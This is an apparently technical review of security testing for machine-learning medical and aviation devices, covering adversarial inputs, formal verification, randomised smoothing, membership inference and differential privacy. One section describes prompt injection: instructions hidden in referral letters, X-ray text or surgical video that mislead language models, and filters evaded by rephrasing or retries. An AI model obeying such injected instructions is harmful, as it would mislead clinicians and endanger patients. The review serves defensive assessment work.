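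The same memory makes it easier to plant a false sign, because the car needs to recognize it only once. With a 10% chance of recognition at each of ten moments, the car would register the false sign about 65% of the time. A test of the model alone would rank the two attacks in the wrong order, giving the first a 90% success rate and the second 10%.

These results are weak evidence that the cars are safe. An attack that fails in three out of three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The team drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons and did not try attacks designed with knowledge of the cars' software. The experiment does show that an attack's success or failure against a model does not establish whether it will work against the product.

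For the X-ray device, "the whole system" means the path from the scanner to the radiologist's screen. Compression on the hospital network might remove faint noise, but an attacker who knows the compression method can allow for it. Finlayson and colleagues add that hospitals take X-rays in standard positions with standard exposure, so an attacker has to handle less variation than on the road.

### Components that use language models

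A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by putting instructions into material that the model should only read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in a document, web page or email that the system processes for someone else. Indirect injection is often more dangerous for a safety-critical component, because the victim is an honest user who may never see the instructions.

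Suppose a later version of the X-ray device also uses a language model to read the referral letter and judge how urgent a case is. Someone who can edit the letter could add a line telling the model to rate the case as routine. If the model also reads images, the line could instead be small print in the corner of the X-ray.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that take both text and video. The researchers showed the models 100 short clips of operations and asked, for example, whether there was any bleeding. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 80% of questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 45% when the researchers injected misleading text into the prompt, and to 50% when they displayed the text throughout the video. Showing it only briefly, at the start or end, had a smaller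 effect.

Less conspicuous messages also worked. When the false message looked like ordinary device information, one model's accuracy on ten clips that showed bleeding fell from 80% to 50%. Asking models to reason step by step helped one model and made another worse. Models newer than these four may resist better, but the team used the same few kinds of message on every model, so adaptive attacks would probably have succeeded more often.

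A common defence is a filter that looks for injected instructions and blocks them. Filters are worth having, but a good test result for a filter alone is weak evidence that the system resists manipulation. Developers usually test filters on collections of known injections, but an attacker can rephrase, encode or translate the same instruction until it gets through. Retrying is also easy. If a filter misses 1 attempt in 100 at random, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The filter is often a language model itself, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that such filters can be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

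Since no current defence gives full protection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that injection will sometimes succeed. The developer of the X-ray device could allow the referral letter to add a flag but never to remove one, and enforce this in ordinary software outside the language model. Testers could then replace the language model's output with the worst text they can think of and check that every flag raised from the image remains. This test gives much stronger evidence than a filter's score because it doesn't depend on guessing what attackers will write. The design could still produce too many false flags, which would need a separate limit.

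### What a test report must contain

Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field routinely cannot be compared, because researchers make different assumptions and use different methods. If a report states its test conditions, an assessor can judge how far to rely on the result. The table lists the essential contents of such a report, with invented entries for the X-ray device.

| Item | Example |
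|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | The model file, the code that prepares images, and a description of every defence |
| Budget | Changes of up to 1% per pixel; separately, shifts of up to 5 pixels and rotations of up to 3 degrees |
| Attacks tried | PGD, AutoAttack, transfer from three substitute models, queries without scores, cropping and blurring, with the settings for each |
| Effort spent | 1,000 steps from each of 20 starting points per image; 300 hours on graphics processors; two testers for three weeks; few new failures after 400 steps |
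| Adaptive tests | An attack that allows for the device's noise filter, and the ideas that did not work |
| Results for the whole system | 3 of 500 flags suppressed after the images had passed through a copy of the hospital network; average extra wait for a radiologist |
| Known failures | The three images; also, shifts of 8 pixels suppress 6% of flags |

The test report should identify the exact version that the testers attacked and give its accuracy on unaltered images, along with the accuracy of an ordinary model trained on the same data. It should also say who did the testing. People who built a defence have a reason to stop when their attacks fail, so results from outside testers with full access are more convincing.

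The way testers combine attacks can change whether a device passes. Suppose three attacks each suppress 3 of the 500 flags, but on different images. The device meets the example requirement, which allows 4, against each attack alone. But an attacker with the model file can try all three in advance and use whichever works on each image, so the correct count is 9 and the device fails.

The test report should describe known failures in as much detail as successes. If it includes the altered images that caused them, the developer can check whether the next release still fails on those images, and an assessor can repeat the test. Failures just outside the budget are also worth reporting, because the hospital may know that its scanners sometimes shift an image by 8 pixels. If the report lists no failures at any budget, the assessor should ask for evidence that the attacks work, such as results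 against an undefended model.

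## What can be proved about manipulated inputs?

When testers attack a model and fail, a better attack may still succeed. Certified robustness removes this doubt by guaranteeing mathematically that no attack within a stated budget changes the output. To certify the result for one X-ray *x* that the device flags, the developer would have to prove that the device also flags *x* + *δ* for every alteration *δ* that changes no pixel by more than 1% of the brightness range.

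Developers have two main ways to get such a guarantee. Formal verification analyses the trained network mathematically and leaves it unchanged. Randomised smoothing replaces the network's answer with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image, and it works even for networks that are too large for formal verification.

### A two-pixel example

Consider a network that sees only two pixels, *a* and *b*, and raises a flag when its score is above zero:

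*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*)

score = 0.3 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

The max(0, ·) step, called a ReLU, is common in neural networks. It keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In the original image both pixels are 0.5, so the score is 0.3 and the network raises a flag. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1.

Bound propagation works out the range of values that each step can produce. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so *a* − *b* lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. A negative score would suppress the flag, so this bound does not rule out suppression, but it does not show that any permitted image causes it either. The bound is too pessimistic because it allows *h*₁ and *h*₂ to be 0.2 at the same time, which would require *a* to be both brighter and darker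 than *b*.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If *a* is at least as bright as *b*, then *h*₂ is 0, and if *b* is brighter, then *h*₁ is 0. The score is at least 0.1 in both cases, and together they cover every permitted alteration, so the attacker cannot suppress the flag. With a budget of 0.2 per pixel, the same method would find the counterexample *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.3, which gives a score of −0.1.

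Modern tools often avoid splitting by keeping each bound as a formula instead of a number. Let *d* = *a* − *b*. With the original budget, *h*₁ is at most (*d* + 0.2)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (0.2 − *d*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *d*, so *h*₁ + *h*₂ is at most 0.2 and the score is at least 0.1.

In a real network, every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. With 300 of them, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. This growth limited early verifiers, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that splits a ReLU only when it has to, which let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. The best current tools compute bounds for the whole problem, split it where the bounds are inconclusive, and drop each case as soon as its bounds settle it.

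### Aircraft collision avoidance

*Reluplex* tested its method on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that tells aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The system has since become the field's best-known benchmark and consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Designers of such systems use machine learning to save memory, according to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025).

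The benchmark has ten safety properties. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Verifiers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems.

The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Verifiers now compete every year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample shows that a network breaks the property as written, and an aviation expert then has to judge whether the situation is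 dangerous.

These proofs are more useful than most certificates for images. Because there are only five inputs, an engineer can describe a whole region of possible encounters by giving a range for each input, and the tool can check all of it. Nobody can describe "every X-ray with a collapsed lung" as a range for each pixel, so image verification starts from one X-ray and covers only images with nearly the same pixel values.

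### How large a network can the tools handle?

Eight teams took part in the competition in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

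The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
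| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its 18 problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, yet α,β-CROWN failed to settle more than a third of their problems, even though the attacker could change each pixel by only 1 grey level out of 255. The percentages are also of little use for judging ordinary images, because the transformer and 100-class sets leave out the images that a basic method could easily prove.

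For language models, the gap is much wider. The competition includes classifiers that screen sentences for safety, but these have only about 4,000 parameters. Another model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proofs cover only what happens after that. They would not protect against a line of text inserted into the X-ray device's referral letters.

### The price of a provable network

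Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it so that its bounds stay tight, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way, which they describe as state of the art. The table shows the three of standard width. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted alteration changes the answer.

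| Images | Limit per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Not settled in 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.8% | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 3.1% | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 0.4% | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison had no certificate, but it classified 75.3% of images correctly under attack with the same 3.1% limit. That is higher than the provable network's accuracy without an attack. The two networks differ in design, so provability may not explain the whole gap, and a stronger attack might lower the 75.3%. But it would have to fall by more than half to match the certified 35.5%, so a hospital would almost certainly be safer with the uncertified model.

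### Randomised smoothing

The other route puts no limit on the size or design of the network. A smoothed device makes many copies of each image, adds random noise to every pixel, runs the original model on each copy and gives the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large an alteration this vote is certain to withstand. When there are only two possible answers, the radius is

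*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where *p* is a lower bound on the chance that the model gives the top answer on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. No alteration smaller than *R* can change the vote. The size of an alteration here is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The proof works by finding the worst possible model for a given *p*. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. The model most vulnerable to this shift separates its two answers with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If *p* is 0.99, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The top answer loses its majority only when the centre reaches the boundary, which takes a shift of at least 2.33*σ*. Every other model with the same *p*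 can withstand a shift at least as large. Since the model being tested could be the worst case, nobody can certify a larger radius from *p* alone.

With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.16. Suppose the X-ray is a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. An alteration of this size, spread evenly over all 50,176 pixels, would change each one by 1.16/224, or about 0.0052, which is about 1.3 of 255 grey levels. The attacker could instead concentrate the change on one pixel, and 1.16 is enough to turn that pixel from black to white.

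The example requirement for the X-ray device allows a change of 1% to every pixel, which has a length of 0.01 × 224 = 2.24. A radius of 1.16 is therefore only about half of what the developer needs. There are two ways to increase it:

- The developer could raise *σ* to about 0.96, but the noise would probably drown the thin line that marks a collapsed lung.
- The developer could keep *σ* at 0.5 and look for a higher *p*. The model would then have to flag all but about 4 in a million noisy copies. To show this with 95% confidence for a single image, the developer would have to run the model on about 800,000 copies without one miss.

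For *p* = 0.99, by contrast, 300 copies without a miss are enough. Random noise can prove something here, although the earlier random trials revealed little about attackers, because the device itself now uses the noise. Its answer depends on all the noisy copies together, and a small alteration to the image can shift their distribution only slightly. The guarantee does not apply to the original model, which an attacker may still be able to fool with a single image. The hospital therefore has to run the smoothed version, which takes hundreds of model runs for each X-ray.

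Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' best model for a radius of 0.5 had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49%. Their best model for a radius of 3 had 44% and 12%. Better training has probably improved on these 2019 results, but the noise needed for a larger radius still obscures more of the image's detail.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the alterations in its budget. A certificate for small pixel changes does not apply if someone rotates the X-ray or puts a patch in front of the scanner. The developer can certify the model against some other kinds of alteration, but has to describe each kind mathematically first.

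It also covers only the images that someone checked. A developer who certifies 500 test images has proved nothing about the next patient's X-ray. One solution is for the device to certify each image as it arrives. If it can prove that every image within 1% of the one it received would get the same answer, the original image would have got that answer even if an attacker altered it by up to 1%. The device could send every image it cannot certify to a radiologist early, though with today's methods there might be too many for this to help.

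The proved property may be the wrong one. Proving that an answer stays the same when the input is manipulated does not prove that the answer is correct, so a device that misses a collapsed lung can still have a valid certificate that its answer is stable.

The verified network may also differ slightly from the one that runs in the hospital. Most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of each step. The rounding can depend on the processor, the software library and the order of the additions. Rounding matters when a score is very close to the boundary between two answers. In 2026 the competition's organisers fixed the software versions for checking counterexamples and stopped letting tools relax the limits on the input. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still change with the details of the computation. The safest course is to require a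 proof with a margin larger than any rounding error.

Finally, the verifier itself can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and Vibecheck had none. Wrong proofs are hard to catch because the organisers usually discover one only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at this type of network, but it had ten penalised answers on other problem sets, and the transformer set contains few known counterexamples that could expose a mistake. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer should run at least two independently written verifiers.

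### How aviation guidance treats formal methods

In its 2024 concept paper, the aviation regulator EASA calls formal methods a "promising" way to show that a model is robust in adverse conditions, but says they seem limited to "local evaluations", meaning checks around particular inputs. It also suggests using them to find adversarial test cases, which developers could add to the training data.

EASA goes further in its requirements for moving a trained model onto the aircraft. Engineers often convert a model to another file format or a simpler number format so that it will run on the aircraft's hardware. In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to verify that this conversion has not damaged the properties they established earlier, and expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. Applicants must also assess differences between the computer used for training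 and the one used for verification, unless they verify everything on the final hardware. These requirements directly address the rounding problem, and medical device makers would benefit from adopting them.

EASA (2026) has since consulted on a third issue of this guidance, which extends it to reinforcement learning and more automated systems.

Industry has helped test whether the methods are practical. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* examined how formal methods could fit into the approval of machine-learning systems. Collins also gave the verification competition its networks for predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts. Some of the properties to be checked concern robustness to changed sensor readings, and others require the prediction to move in the right direction when the readings change. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 problems, so the tools are already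 good enough to use on networks of this size and kind.

### Are partial proofs worth having?

Certificates for image classifiers cover small changes to selected images, and networks that are easy to certify are less accurate. A developer could reasonably conclude that the effort spent on certification would be better spent on testing with stronger attacks. A hospital might also read "formally verified" as "safe".

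But partial proofs can show how good the attacks are. Suppose testers suppress 3 of 500 flags on the X-ray device, and a verifier proves that 430 others are safe. An attacker could then suppress between 3 and 70 flags. Without the verifier, the developer would know only that the number was at least 3. If the verifier could prove 496 of the 500 safe, the device would meet the example requirement against every attack within the pixel budget, including ones not yet invented.

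The range can be narrow. For the CIFAR-10 network with the 3.1% limit, the verifier certified 35.5% of images and was inconclusive on another 1.3%, so the network's accuracy against the best possible attack is between 35.5% and 36.8%. Testing with attacks, however extensive, could not have established the lower figure.

Verifiers can also find failures that ordinary attacks miss. One of the 2026 problem sets, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks such as PGD. A simple tool that searched with PGD found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The networks are artificial, so this does not show how often PGD misses failures in real products, but it does show that PGD can find no failures where many exist.

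For the X-ray classifier, then, certificates are a useful supplement to attack tests, as long as the developer doesn't sacrifice much accuracy to get them. The case for them is much stronger with small networks that have a few meaningful inputs, such as one that sets the dose on an infusion pump from a handful of sensor readings. The developer could state what must never happen over the pump's whole operating range, and current tools could probably prove that it never does or find an input that causes it.

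## How is leakage of training data measured and limited?

An X-ray device that resists every manipulated input can still reveal whose X-rays its developer used for training. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so an attacker can use a model's confidence to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. Developers measure this leakage by running such attacks on their own models. They can limit it by restricting how much any one record affects training, but this usually lowers accuracy.

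### What can leak

Standards often group different leaks together. The FDA's draft guidance lists "model inversion/stealing" as one threat, which combines leaks about patients with copying the model itself. Leaks about patients come in several forms:

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion in the narrow sense | What a typical member of a class looks like | A generic image of a collapsed lung |
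| Attribute inference | A missing fact about a person, worked out from facts the attacker already has | A patient's genetic marker, from their medical history and drug dose |
| Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data | That a patient took part in a study of a rare disease |
| Recovery of memorised records | Part or all of a training record | An image generator's near-copy of a real patient's brain scan |

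Developers mostly test for membership inference, which *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes as the most general form of leakage. If an attacker cannot tell whether a record was in the training data, they are very unlikely to recover it from the model. But a good result on this test does not rule out attribute inference. A model that has learned how a gene affects the right dose of a drug can help an attacker guess the gene of any patient, including those who were not in the training data.

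### Reconstructing faces

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart gave the best-known early demonstration of model inversion in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). They trained face-recognition models on seven photographs of each of 40 people. For any image, the models returned a confidence score for each person. The attack started from a blank image and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise one person's score.

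Reconstructing a face from the simplest model took 1.4 seconds. Online workers then compared the reconstructed face with five photographs and either picked the matching person or said that none matched. They were right about 75% of the time, and the most skilled workers were right nearly 95% of the time. Two more complex models produced blurrier faces. *The Secret Revealer*, a follow-up from 2020, attacked deeper networks using an image generator trained on public data, and improved identification by about 75% over earlier attacks.

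Fredrikson and colleagues also found a simple defence. When the model rounded its scores to the nearest 0.1, the black-box attack produced no image. But they did not test attacks designed to get around the rounding, and rounding does not stop an attacker who has the model file.

The attack revealed individuals because each class represented one person. The X-ray device has only two classes, each with thousands of patients, so the same method would produce at best a generic X-ray. However, Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who used a different method to reconstruct actual training records from the parameters of a two-class network.

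### How a membership attack works

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), is one of the strongest known. It assumes that the attacker already has a copy of the X-ray in question and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. The attack has four steps:

1. Train many "shadow" models in the same way as the target, each on a random half of a large dataset. About half of them will have trained on the X-ray.
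2. Note each shadow model's confidence *p* in the correct answer and convert it to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a score that roughly follows a normal distribution.
3. Fit one normal curve to the scores of the models that trained on the X-ray and another to the scores of those that did not.
4. Get the target model's score for the X-ray and calculate how much more likely it is under the first curve than under the second.

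Suppose the scores average 4 (a confidence of about 98%) when the training data includes the X-ray and 2 (about 88%) when it doesn't, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target's score is 4.5, that score is about 20 times as likely if the X-ray was in the training data, so the attacker concludes that it probably was.

Earlier attacks mostly used the same confidence threshold for every record. This works badly because any competent model is confident about an easy X-ray, even one that was not in its training data. LiRA avoids the problem by comparing the model's confidence on each record with a baseline for that same record.

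### Why the false-positive rate has to be low

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate (the share of training records it identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of other records it wrongly labels as training records), because average accuracy can hide serious leaks. For example, an attack that identifies 0.1% of patients with certainty and guesses at random for the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time for every patient. The first attack completely exposes some patients, while the second is practically useless.

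Average accuracy can hide large differences between attacks at low false-positive rates. On the CIFAR-10 image set, a simple attack with one threshold was right about 60% of the time but identified no training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA's average accuracy was only slightly higher, at 63.8%, but at that false-positive rate it identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100.

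*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) objects that these rates do not show how often an attacker would be right in claiming that someone was in the training data. That depends on what share of the people the attacker asks about were in it. The paper calculates how often such claims would be right for a well-known attack on hospital data and considers the risk extremely low. It adds that membership in that dataset would reveal only that someone had been to a hospital.

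Carlini and colleagues prefer true- and false-positive rates because the share of candidates who are members is usually unknown. The two approaches are compatible, since a developer can report both rates and an assessor can work out the consequences for a realistic group of people. For the X-ray device, membership would reveal that a patient had a chest X-ray at one of the participating hospitals. That is less sensitive than a rare diagnosis, but some patients would still want it kept private.

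### Results on language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute to run on large models because the tester has to train many of them. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. When they trained each model once on an amount of text matched to its size, as is common for large models, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). The attack reached 0.753 on a model trained once on about a seventh of the matched amount.

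Training repeatedly on the same text also made the attack more successful. Training one model twice on half the text, instead of once on all of it, raised the attack's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Against another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Developers of medical image models often make many passes over a small dataset, so the reassuring results for language models may not apply to them.

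Hayes and colleagues also found that identifying a record is much easier than recovering it. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. But an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts to recover even the most exposed of these with 90% confidence.

The paper also criticises earlier tests that reported AUCs of about 0.8. Those tests took their non-members from text written after the model's training ended, so the attack could succeed by detecting newer text. A developer testing the X-ray device could make the same mistake by comparing training images with images from a newer scanner. The comparison images should come from the same hospitals and years as the training images.

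### Results on chest X-rays

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, ran LiRA on models much like the X-ray device. They trained small classifiers on top of unmodified public pretrained image models to recognise 14 findings, including the absence of disease. For each combination they trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of 10,500 patients. The table shows results for two of the pretrained models on CheXpert, a public set of chest X-rays. The last column gives the share of patients for whom the attack's AUC was at least 0.9.

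| Pretrained model and classifier | Diagnostic AUC | Membership AUC | Members identified at 0.1% false positives | Highly exposed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP, neural network | 0.731 | 0.698 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO, neural network | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.4% | 59.6% |

With RAD-DINO, replacing the neural network with a simple linear classifier cut the share of members identified by about three quarters without making diagnosis worse. Shorter training also reduced leakage. Developers should try these measures first because they reduce accuracy little or not at all. RAD-DINO's own training data included CheXpert, so its results may not be typical of new hospital data.

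Suppose an attacker checks 50,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. At these rates, an attacker targeting the most exposed model would correctly name about 124 of the 1,000 and wrongly name 49 other people, so 72% of those named would have been in the training data. With the least exposed model, the attacker would correctly name about 5 and wrongly name 49, so the figure would be only about 9%.

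None of the models would meet the X-ray device's example requirement that an attacker can identify at most 2 in 1,000 training patients at the same false-positive rate. But the attack used the models' scores for all the findings, and the X-ray device returns only a flag or no flag. The more limited output should reduce leakage, though Vassilev and colleagues note that membership attacks exist for such outputs too. An attacker with the model file could still calculate the scores.

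Averages also don't show which patients are most at risk. Askari and Golnari found that patients with unusual images were more exposed, and they cite a larger audit in which the risk was concentrated in a small group of patients. A test report should therefore give the number of highly exposed patients as well as the overall rate. Models trained on small hospital cohorts also often memorise more, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026).

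### Telling memorisation from medical knowledge

Leakage is harder to measure in models that generate medical records, because a correct guess about a patient may come from general medical knowledge rather than memorized records. For example, a model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for one with only high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient's training record mentioned the disease (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*).

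The team gave a model part of a patient's record, removed any direct mention of a sensitive condition, and checked whether the model predicted it. In one case the model often predicted HIV after a very low count of certain immune cells, which is a reasonable inference. In another it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations for a 48-year-old, given a history of falls and little other information. The team flagged that case for further investigation because a prediction with so little basis may come from memorized training data.

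Comparing patients inside and outside the training data gives clearer evidence of leakage. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the records of 228,508 patients. They then gave it the shortest opening section of each test patient's record that distinguished it from every other training record. For patients with depression, the model generated that diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for those in the training data and 16.8% for those outside it, so the attack revealed nothing specific to the training patients.

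The team also trained a second model on records that each ended in a random code, A or B. Medical knowledge cannot help predict a random code, so any success must come from memorisation. The model's preference between the codes had an AUC of 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others. This memorisation is too weak to reveal individual patients' codes reliably. To check that the test could detect memorisation, the team overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, and the AUC rose to 1.000.

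### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what any attack can learn about a single record. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in one record, and let *M* be a training algorithm that includes some randomness. *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

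Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^*ε*, apart from a small allowance *δ*. A smaller *ε* therefore means more privacy.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *S* be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the training data". If the record was there, the probability of *S* is the attack's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

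true-positive rate ≤ e^*ε* × false-positive rate + *δ*

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible *δ*, *ε* = 1 limits the true-positive rate to about 0.27%. The example requirement allows 0.2%, so *ε* would have to be at most ln 2, or about 0.69. With *ε* = 8, e^*ε* is nearly 3,000 and the formula gives a limit of almost 300%, which is no limit at all. (Applying the definition to the models that lead the attacker to say "no" gives a slightly better limit of 99.97%.)

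The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training takes a batch of records, calculates how each one would change the parameters, and applies the average change. DP-SGD adds two steps:

1. **Clip.** If the change from one record is longer than a limit *C*, the algorithm shrinks it to length *C*.
2. **Add noise.** The algorithm adds up the clipped changes and adds random noise with standard deviation *σC* to the total for each parameter.

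Clipping stops any record from changing the total by more than *C*, and the noise hides a change of that size. Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so the developer must add up the privacy loss over all the steps to find the final *ε*.

The developer must also state what counts as one record. Askari and Golnari's CheXpert sample had about three images per patient. A guarantee of *ε* = 1 per image becomes *ε* = 3 for a patient with three images, which raises the limit on the true-positive rate from 0.27% to about 2%. Clipping the combined change from each patient's images avoids this increase. Retraining can also raise a patient's total *ε*, which could reach 5 if their X-rays stay in the training set for five yearly releases, each with *ε* = 1.

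The differential privacy guarantee applies only to the data used in the private training, so it would not protect patients whose images were used to pretrain the public model. Vassilev and colleagues add that differential privacy does not prevent model extraction or reliably hide facts about the training set as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain condition.

### The cost in accuracy

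Clipping and noise affect rare conditions most. Suppose *C* = 1, *σ* = 1 and each batch has 1,000 X-rays. If 500 of them push the parameters in the same direction, their combined push can reach 500, and noise of about 1 makes little difference. If only one X-ray in the batch shows a rare form of collapsed lung, its push is at most 1, about as large as the noise. More training steps would average out some of the noise, but they would also raise *ε*.

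Better engineering can reduce this loss of accuracy but probably not eliminate it. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that near-optimal accuracy can require a model to memorise some of its training labels. When only a few patients have a condition, a model can hardly learn to recognise it without also learning much about those patients.

For the X-ray device, a privacy measure could therefore cause missed diagnoses. The developer should compare the private and ordinary models on rare forms of the condition and on small patient groups, because a loss of accuracy there might not show in the overall figure. In its draft guidance, the FDA suggests differential privacy as a possible control and asks manufacturers who use it to explain how they deal with the trade-offs in accuracy and efficiency.

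### Audits with planted records

A privacy audit estimates how much a training process leaks in practice. The auditor plants artificial records, called canaries, in the training data and checks whether the trained model reveals them. The random codes that Stibbe and colleagues added to patients' records served the same purpose.

Suppose the developer creates 1,000 artificial X-rays and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. Without seeing the results, an auditor uses the trained model to guess which ones were included. With a negligible *δ*, differential privacy limits the expected share of correct guesses to e^*ε*/(1 + e^*ε*), or 73% for *ε* = 1. If the auditor gets 850 right, the true *ε* must be at least about ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.7, less a small allowance for chance. If the developer had claimed *ε* = 1, the code or the calculation must have been wrong.

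Ordinary membership attacks can give a similar estimate. In the chest X-ray study, the attack on the most exposed model identified 12.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The bound implies an *ε* of at least ln(12.4/0.1), or about 4.8.

An audit can prove that a process leaks at least a certain amount, but a stronger attack or more distinctive canaries might reveal more. The mathematical guarantee sets an upper limit, so the true figure lies between the two. Canaries could also affect diagnosis, so the developer may prefer to plant them in a separate copy of the model. The audit would then measure leakage from the copy and provide only indirect evidence about the released model.

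### Does a large *ε* protect anyone?

Developers often choose a large *ε* to preserve accuracy. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release. At that value, e^*ε* is about 330 million, so the guarantee, taken literally, provides almost no protection.

Defenders of large *ε* values reply that the guarantee must hold in the worst case, even for an attacker who knows every other training record and for the most exposed record imaginable. Real attackers usually know much less. Vassilev and colleagues say that the mathematical analysis is often loose, so actual leakage may be well below the stated limit, and that choosing *ε* from theory alone reduces accuracy. Clipping and noise still restrict each record's influence when the formal limit is weak.

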